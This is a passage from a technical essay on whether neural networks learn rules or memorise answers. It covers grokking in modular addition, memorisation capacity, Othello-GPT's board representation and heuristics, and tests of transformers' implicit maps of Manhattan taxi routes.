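| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so the winning margin would be tiny. The network widens the margin by using several circles at once. Nanda and colleagues found five frequencies in their main network (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, the answers next to it score about −2, and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6. Other networks with the same design used different sets of three or four frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the choice of frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which training strengthens components that happen to start out well placed.

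Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network. Removing the five frequencies from its output made it no better than guessing. Keeping only those frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent. So the network depends on the circles for its answers, and the rest of its output slightly hurt its performance.

### What happens during the delay

Repeating the same intervention throughout training shows how the rule replaced the table. Removing five frequencies should hurt performance on the training pairs only slightly if the network relies on stored answers, but severely if it relies on the rule.

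For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the training pairs. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its training and test losses hardly moved, yet removing the five frequencies harmed its performance more and more. The network was developing the rule alongside the stored answers and gradually using it in place of them on the training pairs. From 9,400 to 14,000 passes, the remaining stored answers faded, the weights shrank sharply and the test loss suddenly dropped. The sudden improvement on new pairs therefore came after the network had already built the rule, and the test loss had shown almost no sign of the rule while it was developing.

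### Why the rule wins

Once a network gets every training pair right, it can still reduce its log loss by becoming more confident. The easiest way is to enlarge the weights, which raises the score of the right answer relative to the others. Weight decay counters this growth by penalising the sum of the squared weights, and training settles where the two effects balance.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that this balance decides between the table and the rule. They call a mechanism *efficient* if it produces high scores from small weights. A network can contain both mechanisms, and weight decay shifts strength towards the more efficient one. The table appears first because the network learns it faster. Small weights play the same role here as short programs in the description-length argument.

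On this account, the table should require larger weights as the amount of data grows, because each new pair is another answer to store, while the rule already covers it. Varma and colleagues tested each mechanism separately. Networks trained on random answers, which can only be memorised, needed larger weights to reach a given level of confidence as the number of pairs grew. In networks that relied almost entirely on the rule, the size of the weights needed did not depend on the number of pairs.

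There should then be a *critical dataset size* at which the two mechanisms incur the same weight-decay penalty, and below it training should favour the table. If so, a network that has already learned the rule should go back to memorising if it continues training on too few pairs. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table until they were perfect, then continued with only a small part of it. Below a certain size, accuracy on the missing pairs fell almost to zero. As they had predicted, the strength of the weight decay didn't change this threshold, because stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both mechanisms.

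The rule was true and complete, and every pair in the reduced training set still fit it, but the network dropped it because storing the few remaining answers took smaller weights. As with the calendar, training favors the true rule only when the data contain enough cases to make the rule more efficient than storing the answers.

Near the critical training-set size, a network can also remain a mixture of table and rule. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of that size. At least six ended with middling accuracy on new pairs, and one settled at 83 per cent. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes before they became perfect.

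Even with enough data to make the rule more efficient than the table, a network may not find the rule in a reasonable time. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking within 40,000 passes when they trained on 20 per cent of the table, or about 2,550 pairs, although that is well above the critical size. With 60 per cent or more, the network improved on training and test pairs at the same time.

### Training without weight decay

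Weight decay does not seem to fully explain grokking. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks trained without it did not grok and showed no sign that the rule was forming. But in Power and colleagues' famous division example, the network grokked without any weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this as the biggest limitation of their theory, and suggest that ordinary training has a weaker tendency in the same direction as weight decay.

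*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traced the failure without weight decay largely to rounding. A network converts scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 2⁻²³ to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the right answer's score is about 16 ahead of every other, the computer gives it a probability of exactly 1, and the loss is exactly zero. That example then no longer pushes the right answer's score up or down. If this happens to enough training pairs, learning stops while the network is still a table.

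To test this explanation, they replaced the exponential with a function that grows much more slowly. Networks trained on 40 per cent of the table had previously stayed at chance on new pairs, but with this change they learned the rule without weight decay. Their weights grew substantially as they learned, so grokking does not require the weights to shrink.

A second change removed the delay. Prieto and colleagues found that, after a network has fitted its training pairs, most of each update only enlarges the existing weights, which makes the network more confident without changing its answers. When they removed that part of every update, a network learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100 per cent accuracy on the test pairs within 400 steps, with no initial period of memorising.

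These results count against the simplest version of the efficiency theory, in which the move to the rule depends entirely on a penalty on large weights, but they are compatible with a broader version. Prieto and colleagues cite proofs that, in certain networks, plain training keeps increasing the lead of the right answer relative to the size of the weights, even as the weights grow. That ratio is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. Plain training may therefore also move towards the more efficient mechanism, as long as rounding does not stop it first.

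The delay seems to depend on the details of the training. Prieto and colleagues eliminated it by giving each number a random 14-digit binary code instead of its own input unit, which made the pairs harder to memorise. Conversely, in *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and other methods without neural networks, and suggested that it could occur wherever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution.

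### More data than a network can store

Nanda and colleagues' network has enough room to store every training answer, so a lack of capacity can't be why it learns a rule. It has roughly 226,000 parameters, and the 3,830 training answers amount to about 26,000 bits, at log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits each.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information transformers can store per parameter. They trained transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each sequence contains exactly 704 bits and no rule can shorten it, so a network can predict the training sequences better only by storing information about them. The amount stored rose with the size of the dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A network with 6.9 million parameters stored at most about 25 million bits,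 the content of some 36,000 sequences.

Other estimates differ, partly because they measure different things. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives 0.78 for its own transformers trained on random labels. Even at the lowest figure, the network would have almost seven times the capacity needed to store the modular addition answers.

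Limited capacity does seem to matter for language. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text, the networks stored details of individual passages until the dataset reached their capacity. As the dataset approached that size, the networks got worse at predicting new text. Beyond it, they improved quickly and stored less about particular passages. Morris and colleagues suggest this may be because a network without room for each passage has to share information between them. They also call this grokking, but it comes from adding data, whereas Power and colleagues' network changed while training longer on the same data.

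Large language models are far beyond this point. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes, which is too little for a complete table of the training text. But we cannot tell from its storage capacity whether the network has learned a world model or a large set of heuristics.

### More tasks than a network can recall

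The variety of the training data matters separately from its amount. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a collection of small problems. Each problem has a hidden list of eight weights, and each example consists of eight input numbers and their weighted sum plus some noise. The network sees up to 16 examples and must predict each output from its inputs and the examples before it. In training, the lists of weights came from a fixed set. The researchers varied the size of this set and tested the networks on new lists.

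They could calculate exactly how two ideal predictors would behave. The first stores every list in the training set and averages them, counting those that fit the examples so far more heavily. No predictor can do better on the training problems, but it is a lookup table of those problems and does badly on new ones. The second is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that calculates the weights from the examples and is the best possible predictor for new lists.

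Networks trained on up to about 64 lists behaved like the table. With more lists they moved towards ridge regression, with the decisive change between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ lists (roughly 16,000 to 33,000). Training on more examples of the same problems brought the network closer to the table below this threshold and closer to ridge regression above it, where it solved new problems almost as well as ridge regression can.

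Above the threshold, extra training sequences moved the network away from the table, and it became good at new problems by not fully minimising its training loss. Pure compression would not produce this result, because with enough training sequences, knowing the lists must save more bits than storing them takes.

Limited room in the network may be part of the reason. Raventós and colleagues found that larger networks have a higher threshold. Their smaller model had about an eighth as many parameters as the larger one and changed over at about 2,900 lists, about an eighth of the larger model's threshold. Two models are too few to establish a law, but we would expect this proportion if networks recall problems until they run out of space. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, which agrees with the evidence from modular addition.

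### Different rules for the same table

Nanda and colleagues reported that every network they trained with weight decay that succeeded on new pairs used some version of the trigonometric algorithm, which *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the Clock. But that paper found that similar networks often use another method, the Pizza algorithm, and switch sharply between the two as researchers change the network's width or the strength of its attention. The Clock adds the two numbers' angles, while the Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between their positions on the circle. The line from the centre through that midpoint lies at half the sum of the angles, so doubling its angle gives the answer. When the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. Networks often run several imperfect copies of the algorithm in parallel.

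*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods carry out a single, more abstract algorithm. Whether they count as one algorithm or two, both arrange the numbers in a cycle, which is the structure of the task. The program that produced the table uses no circles or cosines, so a network can capture the structure of a process without copying its steps. Even on this simple task, the structure did not determine which steps the network would use.

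The evidence for a move from table to rule is unusually strong here, because researchers can read the rule from the weights and confirm it by intervention. But the test pairs are a random sample from the same table as the training pairs, so the network's success is entirely in-distribution. The network can't take 150 + 7 as input, because it has no symbol for 150. Its rule also doesn't separate the method of adding from the size of the circle. Changing the modulus from 113 to 114 would alter only one number in the true rule, but it would make the network's angle for every number except 0 wrong.

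## Othello: a board tracked by many local rules

In modular addition, a network only has to combine two numbers that it receives directly. In the board game Othello, the right prediction depends on the board position, which changes with every move and is never given to the network. Several teams have analyzed the same trained network, Othello-GPT. They largely agree that it keeps track of the board but disagree about how.

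### The game and the network

Black and White play Othello on an eight-by-eight board, starting with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps one or more enemy discs along a row, column or diagonal between the new disc and another of the player's discs. All trapped discs change colour, so one move can alter squares far from where it was played, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

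In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares such as C5 or D6, where the letter gives the row and the number the column. The input included neither the board nor the rules, and nothing in it indicated that C5 is next to C6. On new games, the network's most probable next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

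Othello-GPT cannot have done this by storing the games. Even if each random move carried only two bits, 20 million games of 60 moves would contain 2.4 billion bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the model could store about 90 million bits.

To test directly for memorisation, Li and colleagues also trained a network on 20 million games that left out one of Black's four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, although none of the test sequences had occurred in training. This rules out a lookup table of games, but not a collection of rules about small parts of the board, because the training games contain much the same local arrangements of discs as the omitted ones.

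### Reading and changing the board

Li and colleagues looked for a board inside the network by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes had error rates above 20 per cent in every layer. Probes with one extra layer, which can compute non-linear functions, got only 1.7 per cent of squares wrong at best. The same kind of probe got about 26 per cent wrong on an untrained network, so the low error on the trained network did not come just from the probes computing the board from traces of the moves.

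They then adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a board with one disc changed, let the network finish its calculation, and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed, down from 2.68 without the intervention. The intervention worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The network can therefore compute legal moves from its representation of the board even for positions outside its training data.

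The linear probes had failed because of the labels they were trained to predict. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes got up to 99.6 per cent of squares right, compared with 75 per cent for linear probes trained on black and white. The network predicts moves for both players, and swapping all the colours turns Black's legal moves into White's, so one set of rules about "mine" and "yours" can serve both. But a black disc that is "mine" on one turn is "yours" on the next, so the network's code for black and white reverses every turn. A linear probe for colour cannot follow that reversal because it gives each activation a fixed weight.

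With these labels, Nanda and colleagues could turn a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors. They could also erase a disc, with 0.02 errors.

The evidence that Othello-GPT tracks the state of the board is about as strong as such evidence gets, because decoding and intervention both work. Both worked in only some of Brodjian and colleagues' networks. However, the 99.6 per cent accuracy is per square, so with 64 squares there is still an average of about one wrong square in every four boards.

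### How the network works out the board

In 2024, another team studied how Othello-GPT works out the board from a list of moves, and the legal moves from the board. They focused on individual *neurons*, the units in each block that become active when their input matches a particular pattern and then add something to the network's running calculation. They thought the network most likely uses many independent rules, each tied to one part of the board, but they could not rule out that it also uses a single short algorithm.

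*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these rules. When A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". A4 is on the top edge, and the other three squares are directly below it. A disc placed there often captures discs further down the column. Because it is now the other player's turn, those discs belong to that player's opponent.

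The rule is a heuristic because it is sometimes wrong. The move to A4 might have trapped discs only along the top row or a diagonal, leaving B4 or C4 as "mine". The neuron still fires, and later layers have to correct the mistake. The rule also works in only one place on the board, so the same arrangement one column to the right needs another neuron. When the 2024 team followed individual squares through the layers, they often saw the network's estimate go up and down several times before it settled, as it would if the network were adding together many unreliable rules.

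The second step, from board to legal moves, looks different. A square is legal only if it has a line of one or more enemy discs next to it, with a friendly disc at the far end. Counting every starting square, direction and length of line gives 1,036 such patterns, including 76 for the four centre squares, where nobody can ever play. The 2024 team looked for neurons that fire when any of a small group of these patterns is present, all of which make the same move legal. They scored each neuron with F1, which is 1 only if the neuron fires exactly when a pattern in its group is present. In three of the later layers, neurons with an F1 above 0.99 covered 75.2 per cent of the patterns.

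A complete set of such neurons would be the actual rule of Othello, written out case by case, so they are hardly heuristics. The set would differ from the textbook rule only in length, with a thousand entries instead of one sentence.

The team also found neurons that respond mainly to how many moves have been played. The move number is a useful clue in random games because corners are never legal in the first few moves and are more likely to be legal late in the game. If the network relies on this clue, it is using something closer to a shortcut, because the connection between move number and legal squares depends on how the games were generated.

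Singh and colleagues automated the search. For each neuron, they fitted a small decision tree, a series of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move, to predict the neuron's activity. In layer 5, the sixth of the eight, the trees accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When they replaced neurons fitted this well across several layers with the trees' predictions, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed those neurons instead.

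They also switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. Outside the central sixteen squares, this cut the probability of the move to less than a tenth of its former value in 34.4 per cent of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 7.9 per cent of those where a different pattern did. So the neurons have the effect their trees predict, but in most positions the move kept at least a tenth of its probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms also contribute, and more than half of the layer's neurons do not fit a small tree.

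### Evidence for something more general

Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, proposes one of those other mechanisms. The attention layer in each block brings in information from earlier positions in the move list, and it seems to copy each disc's colour from the network's estimates at those positions. It gives more weight to recent moves, and especially to the move at which the disc last changed colour. In one game, the network wrongly estimated at move 18 that D3 was white. At move 19, the attention layer corrected the error using the estimate from move 16, when the disc had turned black. A simplified version of this mechanism matched the attention layers' actual output on who owned a disc 81.8 per cent of the time.

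Copying a colour forward makes sense for any square and resembles how a person keeps a board up to date. Maar also tested whether single neurons carry out the flips. He listed rules that each specify a direction, the number of discs to flip and the square of the disc at the far end of the line. He assigned neurons to each rule, then silenced every neuron except those whose rules applied to the current move. The network's flips were no more accurate than with all the neurons silenced, except in later layers where many neurons remained active. He calls this mild evidence against the theory that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, but adds that he tried only one family of rules and may have had a bug in his code.

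The result suggests that tracking the board relies on groups of neurons and on attention, and that the A4 neuron may be an unusually tidy example. It does little to weaken the evidence about the pattern neurons, which concern the other half of the task.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and looked for a mapping that would align one model's internal activations with another's. The similarity after mapping reached 97.2 per cent for one pair. They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

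That conclusion is hard to accept as it stands. The comparison used networks trained on only 20,000 games, and with the random games, the top predictions of such networks were illegal between 24 and 38 per cent of the time. These networks therefore did not yet share a working model of Othello. They could also have resembled each other because they had learned the same heuristics.

With the full set of almost 24 million random games, every model Yuan and Søgaard tested made fewer than 0.1 per cent illegal predictions for the next move. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. The score depends only on whether the moves are legal, although Yuan and Søgaard connect the difficulty with strategy and planning. A program that tracked the board exactly could produce a legal second move as easily as the first, because a game extended by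 one legal move is still a legal game.

### The inductive bias probe

Ordinary probes show what researchers can read from a network, but not whether the network would use the board to learn something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this, the *inductive bias probe*, which they also applied to planetary orbits.

The researchers give a trained network a small new task, in which the answer depends only on the board, to see how it generalises. A program randomly assigns 0 or 1 to every board, then labels each of 100 move lists with the number assigned to the board it leads to. The researchers train a copy of the network on these examples and record its answers for other move lists. They repeat this with 100 different random assignments.

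Let x and x′ be two move lists, φ(x) the board that x leads to, and m_D(x) the answer for x after training on the small dataset D. Let same(a, b) be 1 if a and b are equal and 0 otherwise, and let E stand for the average over datasets and pairs of lists. The first score measures whether the network *respects* the state:

R-IB = E[ same(m_D(x), m_D(x′)) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

This is how often two routes to the same board get the same answer. The second measures whether it *distinguishes* states:

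D-IB = 1 − E[ same(m_D(x), m_D(x′)) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

This is how often different boards get different answers. Both scores are needed because a network that always answered 0 would give the same board the same answer every time but never distinguish between different boards. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

The researchers tested five kinds of network, including a transformer larger than Othello-GPT. After training on Othello games, each network's top prediction was legal more than 99 per cent of the time. For comparison, they also ran the probe on networks of the same design that had not been trained on any games.

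| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained on Othello | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

The untrained RNN, an older design that reads the moves one at a time, answered each move list almost independently of the others, much as a lookup table would. Training on Othello made four of the five designs better at treating two move lists alike when they led to the same board, but made no difference to the transformer. It made all five worse at telling different boards apart.

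Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were treating different boards as the same if they had the same legal moves. They split the pairs of different boards by whether their legal moves matched and calculated D-IB for each group. The transformer scored 0.458 when the legal moves were the same and 0.625 when they differed, and the other four networks showed the same pattern. Boards with the same legal moves are probably alike in other ways too, which may account for some of the gap.

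A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Networks that had already learned Othello were trained to output the whole board. Mamba networks often got some of the discs wrong, but the legal moves on the board they produced frequently matched those on the real one. In those cases, the networks had recovered enough of the board to work out the legal next moves.

These networks still have usable knowledge of the board. Vafa and colleagues also trained them to answer ordinary questions about it, such as which colour has more discs. On these questions, the transformer that had learned Othello reached 95.6 per cent accuracy and the untrained one 75.4 per cent, although the first had the worse probe scores. The probe is a severe test because it uses only openings of up to ten moves, all leading towards a single board, and its labels are random. A network that tends to give similar boards similar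 labels would score worse at distinguishing states, but the same tendency helps when counting discs.

### Why the next move requires so little

Two short games show how the training task allows boards to merge. Othello-GPT's games start with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black opens with C5 in one game and D6 in the other, and both moves trap the white disc on D5.

| | Black opens with C5 | Black opens with D6 |
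|---|---|---|
| Black discs | C5, D4, D5, E5 | D4, D5, D6, E5 |
| White discs | E4 | E4 |
| White's legal moves | C4, C6, E6 | C4, C6, E6 |
| Black's legal moves if White plays C6 | C7, D6, E3, F4 | B6, C5, E3, F4 |

The boards are different, but White has the same three legal moves on both. The games are random, so the best possible prediction for either board gives each move a probability of one third. A network that treated the boards as identical at this point would predict just as well, so training on this prediction alone would not teach it to distinguish them.

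The difference matters one move later if White plays C6, whereas after C4 Black's legal moves are still the same in both games. After C6, a person who had forgotten where Black opened could not work out all of Black's legal moves. The transformer can, because it still has the complete list of moves and can recalculate what it needs. It therefore doesn't need to carry a full board from one move to the next.

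A predictor that assigned probabilities to every possible continuation of the game, instead of only the next move, would have to distinguish these two boards. Training on next moves does eventually supply the difference, since the next move after C6 is also a training example, but it doesn't require the network's activations to contain that difference any earlier. Researchers can look for the resulting errors by forcing the network into detours.

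### Which programs are cheap for a transformer

Compression would seem to favour a short program for Othello, one that keeps a board and, after each move, checks eight directions and flips the trapped discs. A few nested loops can do this for every square. If Othello-GPT has learned a thousand separate patterns instead, the argument from compression appears to have failed.

Commenters on the 2024 findings replied that a transformer may not be able to run this program. The program has to handle moves in order, because which discs move 30 flips depends on the board after move 29. A transformer processes a list of moves through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can use what lower layers computed at earlier moves, but not what its own layer or any higher one computed there. So if the board after move 29 is complete only after layer 5, only layer 6 and above can use it for move 30. Othello-GPT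 has eight layers, but Nanda and colleagues note that updating the board move by move would take as many layers as the longest game has moves, which is 60.

The network therefore has to work on all the moves more or less at once, using partly finished boards. It makes sense to do this with rules that are probably right and others that correct them. The colour-copying that Maar describes is consistent with this, since it averages over several partly finished boards.

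A transformer also has no efficient way to loop over the board. It applies the same weights at every position in the move list, so a mechanism that works at move 10 is available at move 40 without extra weights. But it doesn't share weights between squares, so checking for the same pattern in 20 places during one pass takes something like 20 copies of the check. A computer program for legal moves would look similar if an engineer built it as a parallel circuit, with separate hardware for each check and no loop. One commenter suggested asking whether a short program could generate the whole list of rules. A short program clearly could generate the rules for the pattern neurons, which makes them an algorithm written out in full, but it is much less clear whether one could generate rules like the one about A4.

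Even so, many local rules may be close to the shortest description of Othello that an eight-layer transformer can express. This is a conjecture. The commenter who argued for it had not found a more systematic method that would fit, but said he had not thought about it very hard. Othello-GPT is also large for its task, and the 2024 team suggested that a smaller network might have to find a more compact method.

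Separate rules take more data to learn. A learner with one rule for the whole board can learn from every flip anywhere, while a rule for one corner can be learned only from examples in that corner. A person who had worked out the general rule would not need millions of games to apply it in every corner. The error rates that Yuan and Søgaard report for one of their models, GPT-2, are what one might expect from a learner with separate rules. Illegal predictions fell from 49.2 per cent with 2,000 random games to 26.8 with 20,000, 13.6 with 200,000 and 10.4 with 2 million, and dropped below 0.1 per cent only with the full set.

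Othello-GPT can therefore both have a world model and use heuristics. Its representation of the board meets the conditions that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later proposed for a learned and causal world model. The heuristics concern how the network computes that representation, and the evidence favours a mixture of local rules and more general copying over anything like the short program.

The mixture also changes during a game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the network often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than it computes the correct board. Most squares are full by then, so simpler clues may be enough. Yet when they altered the network's internal board in these late positions, its predictions still changed to match, with an average of only 0.112 errors.

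## Taxi routes and small artificial worlds: whether local steps add up to a map

A street map is much like a board game, in that only some moves are legal at each junction and each move leads to another junction. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi directions in Manhattan and tested whether a network that predicts legal turns has also learned how the streets connect.

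### Good directions

Vafa and colleagues took pick-up and drop-off points from New York taxi records and generated routes between them on a map of 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave the origin, the destination, a list of compass directions such as N or SW, and an end marker. The origin and destination were given only as labels, and the junctions between them were not named.

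They made three training sets: 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million "noisy" shortest routes, and 91 million random walks. For the noisy routes, they randomly altered the street lengths to mimic traffic before finding the shortest route.

By ordinary standards, all three networks did very well. Given new pairs of origin and destination, they produced legal routes 96 to 99 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible. Nearly every next turn they predicted was legal, and a linear probe could usually recover the taxi's current junction.

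However, a predictor can have a high rate of legal moves and still capture little of a game's rules. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a simplified Connect 4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. A predictor that always gives each column a probability of one seventh contains no information about the board, but it makes no mistake until a column fills up. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, its next move is legal on more than 99 per cent of boards. Vafa and colleagues prove that a predictor must capture the rules if it predicts next moves perfectly on every possible sequence, but a nearly perfect predictor can be far from capturing them.

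### Two tests on a four-junction map

Their stricter tests come from the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about systems with a finite number of states. Suppose a town has four junctions, A, B, C and D, joined by three two-way streets in the shape of a U. A is at the top left, B is below A, C is to the right of B, and D is above C. No street joins A and D.

A taxi that starts at B and drives east, then north, ends at D. So does one that starts at D and drives south, then north. Both taxis can then legally continue in the same ways, for instance south and then west. If a network allows this continuation after one route but rules it out after the other, it isn't treating the two routes as leading to the same place. Vafa and colleagues check for this with their *compression* test. They sample 30 continuations to which the network assigns a high probability after one route, and check that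 it gives every turn in them a probability of at least 1 per cent after the other. A single turn below that threshold counts as a failure.

The *distinction* test uses routes that end at different places. At both A and D, the only legal turn is south, so a network that treated them as the same place would still predict the next turn correctly. But south and then east is legal only from A, because driving south from D leads to C, where no street goes east. The theorem guarantees that for any two different states, some sequence is legal from one but not the other, as long as the description of the system has no redundant states.

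The distinction test has two scores. Recall is the share of the shortest true separating sequences that the network accepts after one route and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the network's separations that exist on the real map. A network that treated A and D as the same place would have a recall of zero for that pair, however well it predicted next turns.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Junction found by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
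|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Even the random-walk network failed the compression test half the time, though it would have passed every time if the test had covered only the next turn.

### Impossible streets and forced detours

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map that each network's routes implied. They kept the real junctions and added a false street only when a route contained a turn that no real street allowed. In the map drawn from 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes, some streets labelled north-west ran east, and others would have needed flyovers. As a check, the researchers randomly corrupted correct routes at the network's error rate. These routes produced a map much closer to the real one, so the researchers concluded that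 the network's map was incoherent and that its flaws did not come from a few slips.

To see whether this mattered in practice, the researchers introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a route to the destination. The network then had to continue from the new position.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
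|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training set average roughly 40 turns, so replacing 1 per cent of turns changes at least one turn in about a third of routes. Nearly a third of routes failed, which suggests that one unexpected turn was usually enough to ruin a route. A shortest route never includes a wrong turn, so the training set contained no examples of recovering from one. The random-walk network was trained on routes that wandered all over the city, and it performed well until three-quarters of its turns were replaced. At that rate, its success fell to 51 per cent when the replacement was always the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability.

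The result was the same in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two networks from the original Othello-GPT study, one trained on championship games and the other on random legal games. Both produced legal games every time when left alone. When the researchers replaced one move in ten at random, 5 per cent of the championship network's games remained legal, compared with 97 per cent of the random-game network's. Their compression scores were 0.00 and 0.98 respectively. The random-game network may still treat different boards as the same when they allow the same legal moves, since it can reread the full move list.

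Champions and drivers on the shortest route avoid most legal moves, so records of what they do leave out most of the game or the city. But size could also explain why the random walks gave better results, since they had 4.7 billion tokens compared with 120 million for the shortest routes, and Vafa and colleagues used a larger network for them. The noisy routes had 14 times as many tokens as the shortest routes and a network as large as the one for random walks, but that network still did badly. Variety therefore seems to matter more than volume. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) generalizes this into a rule that a model learns only as much of the world's structure as is required to account for its data.

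### A good map and a lost taxi

Reconstructing a network's map from its mistakes is difficult partly because a driver with a perfect map also makes illegal turns if she is wrong about where she is. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk network and found that its illegal turns come largely from errors in tracking its location.

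The researchers averaged the network's activations over many rides through each junction to get a characteristic pattern for it. For 99.6 per cent of junctions, matching the activations on new rides against these patterns identified the taxi's position at least nine times in ten. They then replaced the pattern for the taxi's actual junction with that of another junction one move from the destination. For 94 per cent of the junctions they tested, the network in most trials chose the turn that would reach the destination from the substituted junction. Further probes predicted where each legal turn would lead, with 89.2 per cent accuracy at junctions excluded from their training.

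The network also encodes the direction of the destination. Removing this encoding left more than 99 per cent of moves legal but cut the success rate for the most distant destinations from 94 to 23 per cent. So the network uses separate mechanisms for making legal moves and for reaching the destination.

The network makes errors because its patterns for about 4,500 junctions overlap, so activating one partly activates others. When the signal for the taxi's position is weak, the pattern for a wrong junction can become the strongest, and the network then predicts turns that are legal at that junction. Most of these errors are harmless, because junctions with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, and the network can often recover the taxi's position from earlier junctions on the route.

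The signal is especially weak late in a long ride that is still far from its destination. Training rides typically started 9 moves from their destination, and the rides used to draw the map typically started 32 moves away. Positions at least 60 moves into a ride and 20 from the destination made up 0.1 per cent of positions in ordinary rides and 5.4 per cent in the test rides, but they accounted for 57.4 per cent of the test rides that left the streets. The tangled map therefore shows what happens under a distribution shift.

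Beckmann and colleagues argue that the compression test has the same problem. They examined 146 pairs of routes to the same junction, 94 of which had failed the test. In all 146, the activations at the end of both routes matched the correct junction. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the two routes still led to the same junction. The score therefore depends heavily on how hard the rest of the journey is.

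Strengthening the correct junction's pattern after every move raised the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691 and success with detours from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. This supports the paper's explanation, but the network still fails often even with this added signal of its location, so either the intervention is crude or something else is also wrong.

The new analysis supports the existence of a map mainly in the random-walk network. In the network trained on shortest routes, only 12.7 per cent of junctions passed the same decoding test, and the probes found the right next junction 23.5 per cent of the time. With noisy shortest routes, these figures were 17.1 and 12.2 per cent. The 91 and 92 per cent in the first table aren't directly comparable, because they come from a different kind of probe and are averages over positions on routes, which gives busy junctions more weight. Vafa and colleagues'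 conclusion that the map is missing therefore still seems right for the two networks that handled detours worst.

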